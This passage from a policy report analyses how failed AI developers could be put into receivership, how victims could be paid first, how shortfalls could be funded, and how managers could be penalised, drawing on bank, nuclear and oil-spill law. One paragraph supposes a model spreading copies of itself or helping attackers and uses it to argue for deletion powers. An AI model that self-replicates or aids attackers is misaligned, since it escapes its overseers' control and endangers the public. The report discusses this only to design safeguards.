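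A sale becomes more attractive as staff leave, because a rival can offer them shares and long-term jobs, while a bridge company can offer little more than cash bonuses. But few companies could afford the computing power to run a leading model, and most of those already compete with the failed developer. The authority would have to choose between the best price and a less concentrated market, as the FDIC did with First Republic. It could sell the customer contracts and office equipment to the highest bidder, but sell the model weights only to a buyer that had passed a security inspection. That restriction would probably lower the price and leave less money to compensate injured people.

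Public ownership of AI companies is now debated more widely. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported that US officials were considering public stakes in AI. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), called for outright nationalisation. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, objects that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. This objection is weaker against a receiver that must sell the company by a fixed date than against permanent public ownership.

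### The Won't Get Fooled Again Act

The think tank New Consensus has drafted a plan for permanent public ownership. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would turn large banks and AI companies into public institutions when they fail. Its main concern is that an AI investment bubble could burst and bring down the banks that financed it. For AI companies, it would work as follows:

1. A council made up of the Treasury and the heads of four agencies would designate companies as systemically important. It would consider their size, their links to the financial system, whether essential services depend on them, and whether customers have alternatives.
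2. If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, a new agency called FDIC-Tech would take control, remove the managers and keep the service running.
3. The agency could issue preservation orders forbidding the company to delete data, code or model weights.
4. It would take on the company's senior debt, cancel the existing shares and own all the new equity.
5. An AI laboratory would become a non-profit research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Failed data centre companies would become a public computing service for universities, start-ups and public agencies.

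Scientists, civil society groups, government and employees would have seats on the institute's board. The institute would focus on safety research and give academic and non-profit researchers access to the failed company's models under strict safety rules. It could not carry out mass layoffs. Salaries could follow private-sector rates, but the plan would cap them at a multiple of the median worker's pay and replace share options with rewards tied to public benefit. Industry levies would fund the system.

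The plan addresses several weaknesses of an ordinary sale. The state would keep the model weights away from hostile buyers, customers would keep their service, and no rival would absorb the company. Designating companies in advance would also give regulators time to prepare for a failure.

Preservation orders could create a safety problem, however, because they would override any internal "kill switch" or contractual duty to destroy data. That makes sense if managers are trying to destroy evidence, but staff might need to delete some copies of a model immediately if it were spreading copies of itself or helping attackers. A better order would require the company to stop the model, keep one secure offline copy and delete others only with the receiver's approval.

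Under New Consensus's plan, the government would pay very little for the company. The price would be the liquidation value of its physical assets, plus the value of patents and software that have already earned revenue, minus its debts. If a developer's computers would sell for 20, its software is worth 15 and it owes 30, the price would be 5, even if investors had recently valued the company at 400. Elsewhere in the plan, New Consensus says shareholders would always receive nothing, so it is unclear when they would get the 5.

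The plan deals with lenders and shareholders and gives injured people no claim on the company or on the fund that would pay for resolutions. It takes effect only when a company fails financially, so a developer that broke its safety conditions but could pay its debts would stay in private hands.

Some injured people could even receive less than they would in bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has assets of 60 and owes 20 to secured lenders and 100 in damages. Ignoring costs, a bankruptcy court would pay the lenders 20 and leave 40 for the injured people. Under the New Consensus plan, FDIC-Tech would take on the secured debt, and the new institute would keep the assets. Unsecured creditors, who would normally include injured people, would take a significant loss. The plan mentions a buyout price for assets in receivership but does not say that injured people would receive any of it.

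Congress could easily fix that gap by requiring the institute to pay fair value for the assets, with the money going to creditors in their legal order. It could also choose to put injured people ahead of lenders.

### Would ordinary bankruptcy be enough?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that if his company makes a mistake it can't fix, it should fail, and other companies will serve its customers. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes him as saying the economy would be fine.

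Bankruptcy is more flexible than New Consensus suggests. New Consensus mainly compares resolution with Chapter 7, in which a company usually stops operating, but Chapter 11 lets the business continue. A bankruptcy judge can replace dishonest or grossly incompetent managers with a trustee. Safety regulators can generally keep enforcing the law during a bankruptcy, and the government can already block a foreign purchase on national security grounds. Chafetz and colleagues add that courts can appoint an ombudsman to protect personal data, and that they have handled cryptocurrency bankruptcies though the law's drafters never imagined such assets.

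A court can also approve a sale free of earlier claims on the assets. This attracts buyers, but it can leave injured people with only a share of the sale price.

Ordinary bankruptcy is probably enough for a small developer whose customers can easily switch. It is less likely to be enough for a large developer whose model has just hurt thousands of people. Chafetz and colleagues point out that companies in Chapter 11 often need new loans secured on their assets, and that lenders may refuse if it is unclear who owns the AI. Creditors and managers would argue over who should run the company while staff left for other jobs. Bankruptcy also doesn't require anyone to pay victims quickly.

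Some investors worry more about financial contagion. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that an OpenAI crisis could freeze the deals connecting AI companies. Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, warned that falling demand would reduce the value of chips that secure billions of dollars in loans. Singh still doubted that the government would rescue OpenAI. If these warnings are right, they are a reason to prepare for a developer's failure whether or not it broke any safety conditions.

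### Why owners of seized banks receive no compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts have rejected claims for such payment from several owners of seized banks.

Saratoga's owner argued that the government had permanently occupied its property, which normally requires compensation whatever the purpose. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many claims against the government, rejected this argument in 1992. It reasoned that Saratoga had given the government the right to take it over in certain circumstances by accepting federal deposit insurance. Saratoga therefore had no right to keep the government out when those circumstances arose, and no reason to expect compensation. California required savings associations to carry the insurance, but the court still considered the agreement voluntary because the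 owner had chosen to enter the business.

The court contrasted this with the case of the Pewee Coal Company, which the government had to compensate for taking over its mine during a labour dispute. The order allowing the takeover came only after Pewee had started producing coal.

The Golden Pacific court applied the same reasoning to the value of shares. It reasoned that investors in a closely regulated industry could not reasonably expect the government to ignore its own rules. Franklin's owners also lost their claim for compensation, even though they insisted the association had been solvent.

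Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, had no more success. In 2008 Congress gave a new regulator power over both companies, and the regulator took control of them that year with their boards' consent. The Federal Circuit held in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2022), as a later opinion of that court explains, that from 2008 the companies had no right to exclude the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023 (SCOTUSblog's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2023)), and the Federal Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of another shareholder suit.

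### Would consent to reinsurance work the same way?

A developer that signs up for public reinsurance would be in a similar position to Saratoga, because it would receive a valuable benefit and know in advance when it could lose control of the company. But a court might treat it differently for several reasons.

Banks have been closely regulated for generations, but people invested in today's AI developers when no law allowed the government to take them over. If Congress simply imposed that power, investors could compare their case to United States v. Pewee Coal Co., in which the Supreme Court held that the government's wartime seizure of a coal mine was a taking that required compensation. Fairholme Funds v. United States would help the government, because the court rejected takings claims by shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. However, Congress had created both companies, and their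 boards agreed to the takeover. The government would be legally safer if each developer signed an agreement accepting the takeover power before its cover began.

The developer's choice to accept public reinsurance would also have to be genuine. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it had reserved. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in return for the growers' rights. If a developer could not operate without public reinsurance, it could argue that it had likewise received only permission to do business. The Saratoga ruling weighs against that argument, but it is an older decision by a lower court. Optional cover for losses that no private insurer would accept would be easier to defend than a compulsory licence.

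Model weights raise a further difficulty because developers usually keep them secret. The Supreme Court has treated the forced disclosure of trade secrets as a taking in some circumstances, and the Golden Pacific ruling distinguished trade secrets from bank shares for this reason. The New Consensus plan to share a failed company's models with researchers would therefore be more open to challenge than a receivership that kept them confidential. An agreement with developers setting out in advance how a receiver could use their weights would reduce the risk.

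New Consensus also wants the President to use the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to assign a failing company's computers and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech. This could weaken the government's position against compensation claims. In its brief in the Franklin case, the Department of Justice accepted that owners of a railway and a laundry seized in wartime had property rights that could support such a claim. A takeover under a reinsurance agreement would look more like a bank receivership.

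The government would have the weakest case for keeping money left after every creditor had been paid, such as the 15 the made-up developer would still have after causing harm of 40. Bank shareholders receive any such surplus, so a law allowing the government to keep it would need to be justified as a penalty.

The bank cases may also help with developers that place risky work in a poorly funded subsidiary. In *Branch v. United States*, the Federal Circuit held that the government could, without paying compensation, seize one bank's assets to cover losses from the failure of another bank with the same parent. Both banks belonged to the deposit insurance system. Congress could apply this approach to AI by refusing to reinsure a developer unless the other companies in its group also signed the agreement and accepted responsibility for its losses.

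## Paying AI victims first: ranking, funding and a worked example

Once a receiver controls a failed AI developer, it must decide who gets paid, how much and how soon. If Congress copied deposit insurance, the public reinsurer would pay injured people in full, even though the developer had broken its safety conditions. The reinsurer would take over their claims through subrogation and collect from the estate ahead of the developer's other unsecured creditors. No law or published proposal appears to combine these steps for AI, but laws on trucking, oil spills and nuclear accidents use some of them.

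### Pay first, recover later

Trucking law is the closest model for paying victims despite a breach of the insurance policy. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2024) is a standard form that interstate trucking companies must add to their liability insurance. It requires the insurer to pay a court judgment for negligence, up to a fixed limit, even if the trucking company broke the policy's terms or is bankrupt. The minimum cover ranges from $750,000 for ordinary freight to $5 million for some dangerous cargoes.

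Suppose a trucking company sends out a truck that its insurance policy doesn't list, and the driver negligently causes $600,000 in injuries. The insurer pays the injured people and then bills the company for the same amount. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls this a suretyship, meaning the insurer guarantees someone else's debt.

An insurer normally can't use subrogation against its own customer, according to *The Duty to Defend* by the law firm Barclay Damon. An AI law would have to state expressly that the reinsurer can recover from a developer it covers.

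The trucking form has two weaknesses that matter more in a disaster. The insurer pays only after a final judgment, which can take years, and its right to reimbursement from the trucking company is worth little if the company has no money.

Oil spill law is quicker. A claimant normally asks the company responsible for the spill first. If that company denies liability or has not settled within 90 days, the U.S. Code lets the claimant either sue it or apply to a federal fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Subrogation* provision, whoever pays the claimant takes over the claimant's rights. If the responsible cabinet secretary asks, the Attorney General must sue to recover the fund's money, and the government can also claim interest and legal fees. People injured by a developer already in receivership would gain nothing from a 90-day wait, so they should be able to go straight to the reinsurer.

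The reinsurer does not also have to be the receiver. The Louisiana Legislature's *Subrogation to rights of bank depositors* gives the FDIC the depositors' rights against a closed bank, whether or not the FDIC is the receiver. Separating the two jobs would make it harder for the reinsurer to favour itself when other creditors' claims are decided.

Subrogation alone would leave the reinsurer in the same position as the people it had paid, who usually rank equally with bondholders and suppliers. Congress would have to move injury claims up to just below secured lenders and the receiver's costs. Banking has precedents for this, since deposits rank ahead of other unsecured debts and the U.S. Code gives priority to money that the FDIC puts into an orderly liquidation.

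### A developer that causes $50 billion of harm

Suppose a developer is worth $40 billion as a running business but only $15 billion if a court breaks it up, because most of its value depends on customers and staff who would leave. It owes $10 billion to secured lenders and $12 billion to ordinary unsecured creditors. It has also issued $8 billion of loss-absorbing debt, which ranks below its other debts. That leaves shareholders with a stake worth $10 billion.

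One of its models then causes $50 billion of harm. The developer had skipped a required safety test, so it forfeits its cover and owes the whole amount. To keep the example simple, the developer has no private insurance and the receivership costs nothing.

In a break-up, the secured lenders take the first $10 billion and leave $5 billion. If victims and ordinary creditors rank equally, they share the $5 billion in proportion to their claims of $50 billion and $12 billion. Victims get about $4 billion, or 8 cents on the dollar. If a receiver keeps the business running, $30 billion remains after the secured lenders are paid, and the victims' share rises to $24.2 billion. If victims also rank ahead of ordinary creditors, they get all $30 billion.

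The table shows these results and how they change with the harm or the value of the business. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Harm | Business and ranking | Paid on victims' claims | Shortfall | Ordinary creditors | Loss-absorbing debt | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Broken up, equal ranking | 4.0 | 46.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Running, equal ranking | 24.2 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
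| 50 | Running, victims first | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | Running, victims first | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Running, victims first | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 50 | Running but worth only 20, victims first | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Victims gain more from keeping the business alive, which adds $20.2 billion to their payment, than from being ranked first, which adds another $5.8 billion. If the business were broken up, a higher rank would raise their payment only from $4.0 billion to $5 billion.

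With reinsurance, the victims receive their full $50 billion in every version of the disaster, and the state bears whatever the estate can't repay, which the victims would otherwise have to bear. If customers leave and the business turns out to be worth $20 billion instead of $40 billion, the state's loss doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. The state can bear that risk better than the victims can, but it would need a realistic estimate of what a developer is worth after a disaster, because a valuation from before the accident would be much too high.

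The loss-absorbing debt helps ordinary creditors when the harm is $25 billion. They get all of the $5 billion left after victims are paid, but would get only $3 billion if the $8 billion of loss-absorbing debt ranked equally with their claims. It also helps victims when they have no preference, because fewer creditors share the estate with them. With harm of $50 billion and the business still running, victims without a preference receive $24.2 billion, but would receive $21.4 billion if the loss-absorbing debt ranked equally with their claims.

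When the harm is $5 billion, the developer can pay everyone and its shareholders keep $5 billion, unless the law adds a penalty for the breach.

### What ordinary creditors could demand

If an AI law adopted Europe's rule that no creditor may be worse off than in an ordinary insolvency, the ordinary creditors in the $50 billion case could claim about $0.97 billion. They would have received that much in a break-up with equal ranking, but they get nothing when victims rank first. If the estate paid them, the state's shortfall would rise to about $21 billion.

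Congress could avoid this payment by ranking victims first in ordinary bankruptcy as well. Victims would then take the entire $5 billion left after secured lenders were paid in a break-up. Ordinary creditors would get nothing in that case, so resolution would leave them no worse off. The change would be easier to defend if it applied only to debts that developers took on after the law passed, since lenders could then account for their lower ranking when setting interest rates.

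The choice of comparison could matter more. The $0.97 billion is what creditors would have received if a bankruptcy court had broken up the company. They would probably argue that a court could have kept it running under Chapter 11. If the court had preserved the full $40 billion, they would have received $5.8 billion, six times as much. The law should specify in advance which comparison the valuer must use, or this question could take years to settle.

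If the harm were $25 billion, ordinary creditors would have no claim for compensation, because they would get $5 billion in the resolution, compared with about $1.6 billion in a break-up with equal ranking.

A limit on public cover would cause another dispute. Suppose the reinsurer pays only $35 billion of the $50 billion, so victims are still owed $15 billion, and the estate has $30 billion to distribute. If the reinsurer and the victims rank equally, the reinsurer gets $21 billion and the victims get $9 billion, leaving them $6 billion short. If the victims' own claims come first, they get their full $15 billion and the reinsurer gets the remaining $15 billion.

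Depositor preference follows the equal rule, since the FDIC shares recoveries with uninsured depositors. Slovenia does something closer to the second rule for nuclear accidents, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026). When money is short, Slovenia reserves two thirds of the available funds for deaths and injuries. A health or social insurer that has already compensated an injured person must seek reimbursement from the remaining third, along with people who lost property. This seems a better rule for AI, because the state can absorb a $6 billion loss more easily than injured people can.

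### Who covers the missing $20 billion

Trout and colleagues treat losses above roughly $50 billion as almost uninsurable in conventional private markets, so developers, investors or taxpayers would have to cover them.

Developers could pay fees in advance. Trout proposes charging them a fee for each large training run that rises with the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each in a regular survey.

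The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more when their answers are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each expert answers and predicts what share of the others will say yes. If 40 percent say yes when the average prediction was 25 percent, the experts who said yes earn more. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too.

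Developers would still want to understate the risk, because that would lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He accepts that the method needs more testing. It also can't correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share, which is a serious limitation for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

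A fair fee could take a long time to raise enough money. If each of six developers had a 1 percent chance a year of causing the $20 billion shortfall, each would owe $200 million a year, and together they would take almost 17 years to cover it. If the disaster came after three years, the fund would hold $3.6 billion. Under Trout's plan it might hold nothing, because he would spend the fees on public programmes, above all safety research. His fees are mainly meant to make developers pay for the risks they create. To pay victims as well, the government would have to save some of the money.

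Friedman would make rival developers share the excess, modelling his plan on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which the government could estimate from the rival's computing power, model size and AI revenue. If four rivals had shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would owe $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion of a $20 billion excess.

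Friedman hopes this would make developers watch one another and share safety tools. Peers can have real influence, as in the nuclear industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites a case in which the institute took warnings that had been ignored to a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

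But the AI industry may have too few companies to share a large bill. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of the general-purpose models that other AI products run on. If one of them failed, the other two would have to pay most of the shortfall when the disaster had probably scared away their own customers and investors. Friedman's formula also reflects a developer's size more than its care, so a cautious developer with a lot of computing power could owe more than a reckless one with less.

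The Price-Anderson Act spreads such payments over time. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the operators of large nuclear reactors pay nothing into the second layer of cover until damages from an accident look likely to exceed the private insurance. Each can then owe up to $95.8 million per reactor, but no more than $15 million a year, both adjusted for inflation. Collecting the full amount could take seven years. In the meantime, the regulator can ask Congress for money or borrow from the Treasury and repay it from the operators' later payments.

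If a reactor operator can't pay its share, the government may cover it, secure repayment with a claim on the reactor and its revenue, and require the operator to agree that it can lose its licence automatically. An AI law could put similar terms in each developer's reinsurance contract. A $20 billion levy spread over five years would cost the surviving developers $4 billion a year together, which would be easier to manage than a single bill.

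Price-Anderson guarantees victims less than its reputation suggests. For large reactors, it limits total liability to roughly what private insurance and the industry must provide. If damages exceed that limit, Congress undertakes to review the accident and do whatever it decides is necessary for full and prompt compensation, so victims could still have to wait for a vote. AI victims should be paid without that wait, as insured depositors are.

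Investors could also provide the money in advance by buying another $20 billion of loss-absorbing debt from the developer, which would keep the proceeds in Treasury bonds. The estate would then have $60 billion, enough to pay the secured lenders $10 billion and the victims $50 billion. The law would have to stop the developer from spending the reserve on computing power. The developer's existing $8 billion of loss-absorbing debt doesn't reduce the shortfall, because the business has already spent that money.

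A catastrophe bond works similarly. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and they lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that developers would have to pay investors 10 to 14 percent of the sum each year, although the expected loss is only about 2 percent. At that price, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Holders of the loss-absorbing debt might want a similar return, since they would bear the same risk.

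That would be a heavy expense for a company worth $40 billion. The market for these bonds might also be too small. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, at most 2.5 percent of the shortfall, and that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Ready on the day of the disaster? | Main weakness |
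|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fees | All developers, including the one that fails | Only what the fund has saved | Nobody knows the right fee |
| Joint liability of rivals | Surviving developers | Only if they have the cash | One failure could cause another |
| Later levy | Surviving developers and perhaps their customers | Yes, if the Treasury lends first | The failed developer pays nothing |
| Loss-absorbing debt or catastrophe bonds | Investors, who charge the developer for the risk | Yes, if the money stays in reserve | Expensive, and investors may not buy enough |

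A mixture would probably work best. Investors could cover the first few billion, which would give them a reason to check the developer's safety. The Treasury could lend the rest and recover it through a levy. Risk-based fees would be useful even if they raised little, because the failed developer would have paid something before the disaster.

### Lenders, business customers and the public bill

Lenders might respond to a victim preference by demanding collateral. If the ordinary creditors in the $50 billion case had secured their $12 billion, they would have collected it in full, leaving $18 billion for the victims' claims instead of $30 billion. The preference would then have left the state worse off than equal ranking, which would have returned it $24.2 billion. The law would therefore need to limit how much secured debt a reinsured developer can have. It could also rank victims ahead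 of any secured loan above that limit.

Unsecured lenders would charge more if victims were paid first instead of ranking equally with them. In the $50 billion case, the change costs ordinary creditors $5.8 billion of their $12 billion. If lenders thought such a disaster had a 1 percent chance each year, they would want about half a percentage point more in interest. A successful developer could afford that, but cloud companies and other suppliers might also ask for payment in advance, which would leave a struggling developer short of cash.

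Another objection is that not every victim deserves priority. A large company that loses sales because an AI system stops working could have bought insurance or negotiated a better contract, as a lender can, but someone hurt in a hospital could not. France gives bodily injuries priority if a nuclear accident exhausts the available money, and the revised Vienna Convention on nuclear liability does the same for deaths and injuries.

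Suppose $20 billion of the $50 billion is for injuries and the rest is for lost business. If only injuries rank first, the estate pays them in full and has $10 billion left, of which the businesses get about $7.1 billion and the ordinary creditors $2.9 billion. Public reinsurance could make the same distinction, with full cover for injuries and a lower limit for business losses. This would reduce the public bill considerably, though small firms that lost everything would need some protection.

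Taxpayers may object to paying anything for a developer that broke the rules. The main reply, from Trout, is that the government would probably help the victims of a major disaster anyway. If it decides to do so beforehand, it can at least set conditions and secure a high place in the ranking.

It is less certain that the arrangement would make developers more careful. The shareholders' $10 billion stake is gone once the harm reaches that amount, so they lose no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also concludes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Leaders who believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future may not care much about the creditor ranking.

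That is a good reason not to rely on financial losses alone to prevent disasters. But lenders and bond investors are less likely to share those ambitions, and they can refuse to finance a developer they consider careless. The case for paying victims does not depend on whether the threat of losses prevents disasters.

### Money before the final bill

An injured person may need money for treatment long before anyone knows the full cost of the injury.

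Oil spill law deals with this through interim payments. The company responsible must set up a procedure for paying short-term losses, and under *33 USC 2705*, a person who accepts such a payment can still claim the rest. When the oil spill fund makes an interim payment, it takes over only the part of the claim it has paid. If an AI victim received $100,000 for hospital bills and later proved losses of $500,000, the reinsurer would hold the right to the first $100,000 and the victim would still be owed $400,000.

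Price-Anderson also allows emergency payments without requiring victims to sign away their right to sue. But once a court finds that damages may exceed the legal limit, total payments can't go above 15 percent of that limit without the court's approval. If the limit is about $13.5 billion, the court must approve anything beyond roughly $2 billion. This stops the earliest claimants from using up the money.

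A reinsurer that promised to pay every valid claim in full would not need to ration its payments this way. It would still need a cash limit for the first few weeks, since false claims are hardest to detect then.

### Claims that arrive years later

Insured depositors usually have 18 months to claim their money after the FDIC starts paying, and the U.S. Code requires the agency to send a second notice to anyone who has not responded after 15 months. An AI system could cause injuries that people discover much later, for example if a drug it helped to design damaged patients' organs over several years.

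Countries with nuclear power have tried different ways to keep money for such people. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists several:

- Slovakia reserves 50 percent of the money for claims from the first six months, 30 percent for those from the next 18 months and 20 percent for those up to the tenth year. Unused money moves to the next period.
- The Netherlands reserves at least 10 percent of its extra public money, which can reach €3.2 billion, for injury claims made after more than ten years.
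- Spain pays for deaths and injuries first if people claim within three years, but puts all later claims last, behind property damage.
- Sweden pays everyone the same percentage, in instalments, if it expects the money to run out.

Spain's rule would be unfair to someone whose illness first appeared in the fourth year. Fixed reserves can also be unfair if officials misjudge when people will claim. Suppose Slovakia's percentages applied to a fund of $30 billion, and people claimed $20 billion in the first period, $15 billion in the second and $15 billion in the third. The first group would get 75 percent of their losses, the second 60 percent and the third 40 percent. Sweden's method comes closer to equal treatment, because a cautious first instalment leaves money to bring later claimants up to the same percentage. The Johns-Manville asbestos trust paid its first claimants too much, which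 left less for later ones.

Public reinsurance protects late claimants better than any of these reserves, because the state will still exist to pay them. The estate might be gone by then, so the receiver has to hold back money to reimburse the reinsurer. Suppose victims claim $25 billion in the first year and the receiver pays the remaining $5 billion to ordinary creditors. If another $10 billion of injuries then come to light, the reinsurer bears all of it. If the receiver had kept the $5 billion, the reinsurer would have lost only $5 billion. Ordinary creditors would wait several years for their money, but the receiver could pay them interest if no late claims arrived.

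Time limits for suing should start when a person discovers the injury. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, would give people six years from that point. Price-Anderson allows agreements that protect anyone who sues within three years of when they could have known about the injury and its cause.

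### Proving that a model caused the harm

Unlike depositors, people injured by an AI system would normally have to prove both fault and causation, unless the law changed.

The need to prove fault is easier to remove. Trout's nuclear paper proposes making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, so victims would not have to show carelessness. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute's bill also uses strict liability, but it sets no cap and makes every leading developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss. Those developers would then split the cost in proportion to their contributions. If a poorer company had modified a rich company's model, a victim could collect the full amount from the rich one. The bill would add no money if the failed developer had built the model alone.

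The bill applies only to large disasters, such as those that cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. If 60 people had died so far, their relatives would not yet know whether the bill covered them. A reinsurer could solve this by making interim payments as soon as investigators thought the total was likely to pass the threshold.

Strict liability also protects the reinsurer, because subrogation gives it only the rights that the victim had. If the reinsurer pays a victim without asking for proof of negligence, but the law requires that proof for a claim against the estate, the reinsurer may have to prove negligence itself before it can collect. Congress should use the same standard for the victim's claim on the reinsurer and the reinsurer's claim on the estate, or give the reinsurer a separate right to reimbursement like the one in the trucking form.

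Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove what caused their harm, which can be difficult when several parties contributed. For example, criminals might use one developer's model to find a weakness in a hospital's computers and another company's software to attack them, and the hospital might have ignored a warning to update its systems. Logs of what the model did would help, which is another reason for the receiver to preserve them.

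Some injuries can't be traced to their cause. Suppose 1,000 people become ill after taking a drug that an AI system helped to design, but doctors would have expected 600 of them to become ill anyway. The drug caused 400 of the illnesses, but nobody can tell which ones. Each person has a 40 percent chance of being a victim, so none can meet the usual test in civil courts, which is to show that the drug more likely than not caused their illness. If each illness costs $1 million, the developer avoids paying for $400 million of harm. A scheme could instead pay each person $400,000. The total would then equal the harm the drug caused, although the 400 victims would get too little and the other 600 people too much.

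The other creditors would need a chance to challenge such decisions. If the harm is $25 billion, every extra dollar of doubtful claims the reinsurer accepts comes out of the $5 billion left for ordinary creditors. If the harm is $50 billion, those creditors get nothing either way and the state pays for any mistake. In both cases, the reinsurer could pay victims promptly and argue with the creditors afterwards about how much it may collect from the estate. If a court decided that the reinsurer had been too generous, the state would bear the difference, and victims who had claimed honestly would keep their money.

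## Penalising managers and owners beyond the loss of their shares

Resolution can cancel the shares of a failed company, but by then its executives may have collected years of bonuses and sold shares at high prices. If a company can still pay its debts, its owners keep their shares. US law has several ways to pursue the managers of a failed bank. Until the 1930s, it could also require the bank's shareholders to pay money on top of losing their shares.

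### Dismissal, bans, lawsuits and clawback

An FDIC receiver can dismiss anyone at a failed bank, and under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act it must remove the leaders responsible for the failure.

Regulators can also ban a person from working at any insured bank, even if the person's own bank has not failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires them to show three things:

- misconduct, such as breaking the law or following an unsafe practice
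- an actual or probable loss to the bank, harm to its depositors, or a gain for the person
- dishonesty, or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety

A single careless decision would rarely meet that test. Anyone who breaks a ban commits a crime.

After a bank fails, the FDIC can sue its directors and officers for damages if they were grossly negligent. According to Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026), in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, courts generally find gross negligence only in cases of malice or reckless disregard of obvious and extreme risks. The Supreme Court ruled in *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997) that the FDIC can also sue for ordinary negligence if state law allows it.

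In a Title II receivership, the FDIC can reclaim, or "claw back", two years' pay and any profits from selling the company's shares, but only from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. Under the FDIC's rule, a person was substantially responsible if they did not take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same position, and this caused a loss that materially contributed to the failure. The FDIC presumes that top executives, such as the chief executive and chief financial officer, were responsible unless they prove otherwise. The presumption does not cover executives hired in the two years before the receivership to improve the company's finances.

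This standard is easier to meet than gross negligence. But the clawback exists only under Title II, which the government has never used. A 2023 Senate bill would have created a similar power for ordinary bank failures, but it did not become law.

### Powers that authorities seldom use

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial companies. In March 2026, Logue and colleagues reported that regulators had still not put such a rule into force more than 15 years later. They also cite Da Lin and Lev Menand's finding that the Federal Reserve rarely uses its power to hold directors and officers accountable for mismanagement.

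Regulators sometimes ban senior bankers from the industry. In 2020, the Comptroller of the Currency banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life. He also paid $17.5 million because the bank had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo never failed, so regulators can punish the leader of a solvent bank.

The FDIC investigates every bank failure for possible lawsuits but sues only if it expects to recover more than it spends. *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025* (Coates, 2026) reports that the FDIC recovered $106.2 million from such claims in 2025. Only $4.4 million of this came from directors and officers, while most came from settlements with large banks over the alleged manipulation of an interest rate. The larger of the two settlements with managers, for $3.25 million, came from the estate of a Chicago bank's former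 chief executive, more than ten years after the bank failed in 2014.

The total is small partly because few banks have failed recently. In 2014, after the financial crisis, the FDIC recovered $1.1 billion from all types of professional claims. It has reached nearly 1,000 settlements with directors, officers and other professionals since 2008.

But managers may have paid little of that themselves. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover their leaders' legal costs and damages. Logue and colleagues argue that the FDIC pursues managers only when insurers will pay, and in 2013 the agency warned bankers about gaps in their cover. Insurers' payments refill the deposit insurance fund but give managers little reason to be careful. The argument rests partly on law firms' descriptions of FDIC practice from 2010 and 2011, so it may not apply to every case.

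### The suit over Silicon Valley Bank

The FDIC's largest current test is its January 2025 suit against six former executives and 11 former directors of Silicon Valley Bank (Stempel, 2025, *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse*). The agency accuses them of gross negligence and breaches of duty and is seeking billions of dollars. A judge allowed the suit to proceed that October (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*), and it was still open at the end of August 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). No court appears to have ordered any of the 17 to pay.

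In a related case, a trust acting for the bank's former parent demanded $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that, because officers who worked for both companies had mismanaged the bank. On August 28, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed with the FDIC and awarded the trust nothing.

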